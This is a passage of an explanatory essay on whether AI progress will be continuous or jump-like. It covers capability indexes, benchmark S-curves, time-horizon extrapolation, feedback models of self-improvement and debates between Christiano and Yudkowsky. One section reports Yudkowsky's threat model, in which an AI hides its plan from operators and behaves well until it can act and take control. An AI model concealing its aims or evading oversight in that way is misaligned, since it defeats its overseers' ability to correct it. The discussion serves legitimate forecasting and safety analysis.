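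AI Impacts' method, which takes the old rate from past records instead of a fitted line, would make the step larger. The record rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, or 3 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini then reached 136.6 in September 2024, about two years earlier than that rate would have predicted. This is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts required, but ten years is a very coarse measure for such a young field. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra puts that model at 167, and the whole rise from GPT-4 to that score equals about six and a half years of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year.

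The faster pace may also be less general than the index suggests. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models on the results. The fourth, a test of machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier results, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. Epoch also tried curves that reach infinity at a finite date. Several upward-bending curves fit particular measures well, so the data can't establish a precise growth rate.

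### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent

The index rose steadily in 2026, while scores on one test, ARC-AGI-3, rose sharply. The test presents AI models with unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published a paper on the test in March 2026. The paper's April revision gives the best score at launch as 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation's later posts report the other two scores below.

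| Model | Released in 2026 | Epoch's index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155.0 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 167 | 62.7% |

The last column rose more than a hundredfold while the one before it rose by less than 8 per cent. Both can be right because the two scales measure progress differently. Epoch AI converts its index into an expected score on each test with an S-shaped curve. If x is a model's index, m is the index at which a model would score half marks, and s is the steepness of the curve,

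score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − m)))

This curve has the same shape as the formula for chess ratings. Far below m, a model gets almost nothing right, and extra points on the index barely raise its score. Near m, the same number of points raises the score a lot. Far above m, the score has little room left to rise.

A curve with m = 165.9 and s = 0.484 passes through the first and last rows of the table. It is only an illustration, since two points are enough to determine m and s. At 14 points a year, each five-point step in the next table takes a little over four months.

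| Index | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 150 | 0.05% |
| 155 | 0.5% |
| 160 | 5% |
| 165 | 39% |
| 170 | 88% |
| 175 | 99% |

Test scores barely change for the first eight or nine months, jump over about the same length of time, and then level off, even though the index shows the same progress in every row.

Claude Opus 5 is a partial check on this explanation, because the curve was fitted without its score. The curve predicts a score of 11 per cent, but Opus 5 scored 30. A model would need an index of about 164 to score 30 on this curve, which is just inside Epoch's margin of error for Opus 5 (158.9 to 164.7). So a steady rise in general ability could account for the results, but Opus 5 may also have been better at this kind of puzzle than its index suggests, and three models are too few to tell which is right.

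Scores on other tests changed much less over a similar range of the index. GPT-5.6 Sol has nearly the same index as Opus 5. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 65.7 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models use a computer, and that Astra scored 72.6 per cent in about half the time per task. A writer could therefore show either a leap in 2026 by choosing ARC-AGI-3 or steady progress by choosing OSWorld.

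Scores also depend on how people run the test. The foundation reported 62.7 per cent for Astra and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent for the same model with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models. The difference between March's 0.50 per cent and 99.9 per cent is partly due to the change of software.

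Neither record shows a large jump in general ability. Epoch had the data for its trend lines two days before Astra began to reach customers. The line for reasoning models, extended to that date, gives 165.3, with a 90 per cent range from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 167, well inside that range. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that performance on a particular kind of task can change very fast. A company that planned for gradual progress on that task would have had about six months to adjust. But the results include an intermediate score of 30 per cent, and they would also be consistent with smooth underlying progress.

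An S-shaped curve can make a step look larger or smaller, but it can't turn a continuous rise into a jump, and it can hide a jump only where scores are so close to 0 or 100 per cent that nobody could measure the difference. A jump in general ability would therefore show up on the index and on tests that were neither too easy nor too hard at the time.

Even the index isn't a direct test of Google DeepMind's assumption, because Epoch plots it against dates, and the assumption is about inputs. A proper test would compare models trained with only slightly different amounts of computing power, research and data. But developers often keep those amounts secret, and Shah and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates even for GPT-4.

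## Whether forecasting needs a discontinuity

Forecasters can predict very large changes in AI without knowing whether its general ability will jump. Some extend a trend, some model AI that speeds up its own development, and some expect AI to cross a threshold. In each case, one can check how much of the forecast still holds without the assumption of a jump.

### From two days of work to six months

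METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Anthropic says that time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. If both figures hold, the horizon in hours after m months is

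H = 16 × 2^(m/4)

That gives 128 hours after one year and 1,024 after two. For a person working forty hours a week, the tasks AI can do would grow from two days of work to about three weeks, and then to about six months.

In this forecast, the horizon grows by about 19 per cent every month, without a jump. Someone who checked once a year would record an eightfold step each time, but only because they had missed the months in between.

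Extrapolation needs steady growth, because a sudden leap in the fifth month would make the formula wrong from then on. Its weaknesses are in the measurements. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the forecast starts at the limit of reliable measurement, and those tasks couldn't confirm a result of 128 hours. The doubling time is also uncertain. METR's January 2026 figures give about seven months for the whole period since 2019 and about three months since 2024. After two years, the slower rate gives about 170 hours and the faster one about 4,100, which is roughly two years of full-time work.

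### Slow takeoffs that look fast

According to AI Impacts, Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. But it is often unclear what would count as the start or end of a takeoff.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slow takeoff was more likely, because people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before they build the thing itself, and a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would already transform the world. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

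"Slow" is relative here. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19 per cent a year, whereas the fastest doubling in Christiano's historical list took fifteen years.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually and still change total output suddenly, because its part of the economy starts small. In the invented example below, AI produces a thousandth of world output at first. Its output quadruples every year, while all other output grows by 3 per cent.

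| Year | AI part | Everything else | Total | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999 | 1,000 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 1,029 | 1,033 | 3% |
| 2 | 16 | 1,060 | 1,076 | 4% |
| 3 | 64 | 1,092 | 1,156 | 7% |
| 4 | 256 | 1,124 | 1,380 | 19% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,158 | 2,182 | 58% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 1,193 | 5,289 | 142% |

Total output first doubles within a year starting a little after year four and a half. It rose by only two-thirds in the four years before that, so this takeoff fails Christiano's test for a slow one. If the AI part tripled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin almost two years later. The takeoff would then pass, because output would have more than doubled in the preceding four years. Neither economy has a jump or even a kink. Christiano's test separates takeoffs by speed, and a continuous takeoff can pass or fail it.

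### AI that speeds up its own development

In a feedback model, better AI does more of the research that produces the next AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how recent models borrow from the economics of growth. Let C be the amount of computing power and A the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work developers get per unit of computing power. Once AI can do research as well as people, research labour is C × A.

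Two things hold progress back. Twice as many researchers make less than twice as many discoveries, because they duplicate one another's work, and the exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures this loss. Discoveries also get harder to make as the easy ones run out, at a rate that β measures. With a constant δ for the productivity of each researcher, the result is

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, this becomes the growth equation with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. In percentage terms, progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

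Suppose λ is 0.8, β is 0.5, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each later doubling takes about four-fifths as long as the one before. Ten doublings, which multiply efficiency about a thousandfold, take 4.7 years. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling takes 7 per cent longer than the last, and ten of them take 14 years. The same improvement takes about three times as long in the second case, but efficiency rises smoothly in both.

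In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined another route, in which AI also shortens the time needed to train its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one cycle of the loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity. If the generation time has a minimum, growth cannot reach infinity, just as a population growing in fixed steps cannot.

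Generation times would probably have a minimum in practice, because training a model and making new chips both take time. Suppose the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, but never less than a month. The first five generations take just under four years, and after that a new one arrives every month. If each doubles the ability of the last, ability then grows about 4,000-fold a year without becoming infinite at any finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats growth of this general kind, faster than exponential but never infinite in finite time, as the default outcome when feedback is strong. In the example, ability rises in a small step with each generation, and the forecast of very fast growth doesn't depend on any one step being large.

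Whether the feedback is strong enough today is a separate question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities round a loop gives the share of an improvement that comes back as further improvement. If a 1 per cent improvement leads to another 0.3 per cent, which leads to another 0.09 per cent, and so on, the total is about 1.4 per cent. The total rises to 10 per cent if the first improvement leads to another 0.9 per cent, and has no limit if it leads to another full 1 per cent.

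They roughly calculate that current loops are too weak to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. They also allow that AI might get better at tests of AI research without getting better at economically valuable work in general. A laboratory could then report rapid self-improvement while little changed outside it.

### A pile of uranium bricks

A feedback loop that returns slightly less than it receives behaves very differently from one that returns slightly more. The standard illustration is Chicago Pile-1, a heap of uranium and graphite where Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits each split causes.

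If an outside source adds one neutron per generation to a pile that starts with none, the pile contains 1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1) neutrons after n generations.

| Generations | k = 0.999 | k = 1 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 100 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,000 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 22 million |

Suppose one neutron starts a chain reaction in which each neutron produces k new ones on average. The expected total number of neutrons levels off at 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and never levels off if k is 1 or above. But k can pass smoothly through 1, and the expected total after any given number of generations also changes smoothly with k. Only the long-run behaviour changes in kind, so a forecaster can expect a radical change at a threshold without expecting a jump in any quantity.

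*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, reports that Fermi raised the pile's neutron multiplication factor, k, to 1.0006. Radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before he shut the pile down. He had predicted that the reading would climb without levelling off, and he knew that a k about 0.65 per cent higher would have been disastrous.

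*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar number for AI that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. It need not pass 1 at any particular level of ability. It may also pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, just as the three columns of the table are almost the same after 100 generations. Progress can be fast even when the number is below 1, for instance because companies are spending more.

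The comparison with AI is inexact in one respect. Fermi controlled k by moving a rod, and the quantity that grew was the number of neutrons. In simple models of self-improving AI, ability is the quantity that grows, and it also affects the strength of the feedback, which can rise or fall as ability grows. AI could then cross the threshold without anyone choosing to strengthen the feedback, or fall back below it as discoveries get harder.

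### The case for a hard takeoff

In an online discussion of Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky made a strong case for a hard takeoff. He accepted that some part of any process is continuous, and that the Chicago pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical. But the almost critical pile produced hardly any power, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of the speed. He argued that an AI system could likewise have 95 per cent of the necessary ideas and almost none of the effect.

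Yudkowsky's main example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are very similar, but humans have travelled to the Moon and chimpanzees have come nowhere close. Natural selection changed a modest number of genes in ancestors who needed to chip handaxes and outwit one another, and the resulting brain could also design nuclear reactors. He infers that a small change in the design of a mind can bring a very wide range of abilities. Evolution couldn't quickly make that brain a hundred times larger, but the developers of an AI with similarly broad abilities could give it a hundred times as many chips.

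He also argues that a small change in ability can completely change what it makes sense for an AI to do. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of a plan from its operators would expect them to catch it, so it would wait and behave well, whereas one that could hide the whole plan would act. The operators would therefore see only good behaviour until they lost control.

He also does not expect warnings in the economic statistics. Regulations and slow institutions would keep AI from doing much of what it could do, so growth would stay at around 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone. On this view, the absence of a four-year doubling should not reassure us.

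Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers do want usefulness, so if generality helps, they will invest in crude versions of it early on. He also expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees about the order but says the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour. He points to the small difference between a multiplication factor of 0.999, at which a process dies out, and one of 1.001, at which it grows.

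Developments since 2021 have so far fit Christiano's view better. Developers have sold increasingly general systems for several years, and Epoch's index of their abilities has risen steadily. But Yudkowsky had already said that weaker kinds of AI might be around for a few years without making the stronger kind any less possible. His inference from chimpanzees, which rests on one case, shows that such a design exists but not that AI developers are close to it.

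Even this forecast requires only a design that generalises widely, a feedback loop that runs too fast for people to respond, and intermediate stages that look harmless or last only a short time. None of these is a jump in the mathematical sense, so proving that every stage was continuous would not refute the forecast.

### Sudden inventions and gradual effects

The philosopher Max More, another of the 1998 commentators on Vinge, doubted that superintelligence would arrive suddenly. Even if it did, he wrote, its effects on the world would be continuous, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". A superintelligence would need money and cooperation, would have to wait for experimental results, and would often have to work at the pace of slower organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

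Another commentator, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, claimed that a simple "resistive term" can remove any singularity. This is easy to do mathematically. If A starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = 0.1A², it becomes infinite after ten years. Subtracting 0.0001A³ from the right-hand side makes A level off at 1,000 instead. But A still reaches 990 shortly after year ten, so the resistance removes the infinity but leaves almost all of the surge. Whether resistance matters to people living through the change depends on how early it takes effect.

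Vinge replied that the superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on everyone else. He also expected new technologies to be so much better, and so easy to install, that people would abandon expensive older equipment. But he hoped for a slow transition, because it would be far safer.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, develops a view close to More's. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is slow because habits, firms and laws change slowly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them. Narayanan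 and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its methods improve quickly.

One reply is that electricity needed new wires, while anyone with a phone can use a new AI model on the day it comes out. This speeds up access, but a hospital still has to work out which decisions to trust the model with. A stronger reply is that feedback in AI research requires adoption only inside the companies that build AI. A laboratory could progress rapidly while most of the economy carried on as before, although the laboratory would still have to wait for experiments and new chips.

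Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how slowly institutions adopt technology but draws the opposite conclusion. Slow adoption limits what people do with AI, but it wouldn't limit an AI that acted without their permission and had its own means of doing so. They therefore disagree mainly about whether AI systems will remain tools that have effects only when people adopt them.

### Why a jump needs a mechanism

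A trend can support a forecast of continued growth, but it can't support a forecast of a particular jump. Suppose that the smooth curve g(t) fits every measurement up to today. Someone who expects a jump of size J at a later date T is proposing the curve

f(t) = g(t) before T, and f(t) = g(t) + J from T onwards.

This also fits every measurement up to today, whatever J is and whenever T comes. We can't tell from the data whether there will be a small jump next year, a huge one in thirty years, or none at all. Records of other technologies, such as those AI Impacts collected, suggest that jumps happen occasionally, but we can't use them to date this one.

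Knowing the mechanism can supply the missing information. In a pile just below the threshold, the number of neutrons levels off at 1/(1 − k), so its reciprocal falls to zero as k approaches 1. A physicist can therefore measure the neutrons after each new layer of bricks and work out at which layer the reciprocal will reach zero. Fermi calculated that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers, and it did so with 57 in place.

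Von Foerster and his colleagues made a similar calculation for population. One divided by the number of people had been falling in nearly a straight line, which would reach zero in November 2026 if extended. They were wrong where Fermi was right because they had assumed that larger populations would always grow faster, whereas he knew independently how neutrons behave. Even a forecast based on good physics can omit something. In 1954, the Castle Bravo bomb was three times as powerful as expected because its designers had thought that one form of lithium in it would not react.

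No theory of AI is nearly as good as Fermi's theory of the pile. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the main question as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He treated the question as open. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* lists things researchers could measure: how strong the feedback is, how well improvements carry over into the next system, how long a development cycle takes, and how quickly progress gets harder. By measuring these, researchers might learn that a threshold was close before they could see it in the trend.

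Forecasters can describe a mechanism of this kind without knowing what future researchers will discover, so Popper's argument doesn't rule it out.

### Using a regularity to predict its own end

Critics, including the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, object that forecasters of the singularity contradict themselves by relying on a regularity, such as Moore's law, to predict an event that will end it. If the future resembles the past, there should be no break, and if it doesn't, the old trend gives no reason to expect one at any particular date.

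Using a steady trend to predict its own end is not contradictory. A candle that is eight inches tall and burns down an inch an hour will go out in eight hours. That prediction depends on both the steady rate of burning and the candle's length, which can't be worked out from the rate alone.

A 1985 calculation by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how this could apply to AI. Suppose that human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that AI researchers running on those computers then take over the work. Each doubling makes the AI researchers think twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the infinite series ends after four years. The old trend of a doubling every two calendar years breaks down, but Solomonoff could predict this because another regularity holds throughout. Each doubling still takes two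 years of thinking as the researchers experience it. The reasoning is consistent, although physical limits and the growing difficulty of the work would interrupt the process long before four years had passed.

The objection does succeed against a forecaster who extends a trend to some date and then claims that trends are no guide to what follows, without saying what will have changed. Vinge does say what will have changed: minds greater than ours will have arrived. But he needs to explain why their arrival should invalidate every regularity and not just those that depend on people doing the thinking. The objection in this form doesn't apply to Kurzweil, because he expects his curve to continue.

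### Curves and beliefs about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) criticise the curves themselves. They divide writers into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. In their view, the two camps disagree about history more than about computers. Each has to decide whether intelligence can be non-biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether technological progress will accelerate, continue steadily or stall. Fisher and Severini argue that science can't prove an answer to any of these questions.

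Fisher and Severini are as critical of S-curves as of exponentials. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a long-standing opponent of Kurzweil's, fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of people. Use in the United States is now around 92 per cent. Modis had warned that his figure was only notional, but the example shows that the ceiling of an S-curve can be as hard to estimate as the date when a curve reaches infinity. They also do not think that surveys of experts avoid the problem, since people who answer a survey about human-level AI are likely to take the idea seriously already.

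They describe possible futures by comparing bottlenecks, which hold progress back, with innovations, which overcome them. If bottlenecks grow faster, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady. If innovations grow faster, progress snowballs towards a singularity, but even this acceleration is smooth.

Their criticism is strongest against curves that run from the Big Bang to the 2040s, and weaker against forecasts for the next year or two, which people can soon check. The balance between bottlenecks and innovations is also partly measurable, and Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate something very similar. Fisher and Severini cite evidence that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Research effort would then have to grow by about 5.5 per cent a year to keep the rate of discovery steady. That growth is hard to achieve with human researchers alone, but AI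 researchers might make it easy.

### Planning for the wrong kind of change

Planners who wrongly assume continuity will not get the practice they expect. Google DeepMind's plan, for example, depends on learning from each generation of models in time for the next. If one generation leaps far ahead, its developers face it with methods they have tried only on much weaker systems. If Yudkowsky is right about concealment, good results from the earlier tests might also be misleading.

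A plan tied to fixed dates can fail even when growth is continuous. If the horizon doubles every four months, a company that tests its models every six months finds them 2.8 times as capable at each test as at the last. If feedback cut the doubling time to one month, they would be 64 times as capable. The company could instead test after every doubling, however soon it came. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions related measures, such as limits on how much capability may grow in a month and compulsory pauses at set levels. These would help with any rise that has intermediate stages, however steep, but not with a jump that happens within a single step.

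Planners who wrongly assume a jump make different mistakes. They may ignore the harm present systems do, or the evidence those systems provide, because they expect the decisive system to be unlike anything before it. If they name a date and it passes without a jump, people may stop listening to their other warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policies designed for a sudden superintelligence, such as keeping powerful AI in a few hands, can make society less resilient by creating single points of failure. Belief in a coming jump can also help bring it about. Fisher and Severini point out that companies and governments that consider human-level AI inevitable will race to be first.

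Planners can prepare for a jump without forecasting one. People insure their houses against fire without expecting a fire, because the premium is small and the loss would be ruinous. A reliable way to shut down a model is worth having even if a jump is very unlikely, and it would also be useful in a gradual takeoff. Putting all advanced AI under the control of one company or government is a much greater sacrifice, so planners would need correspondingly better evidence of a mechanism for a jump before doing it.
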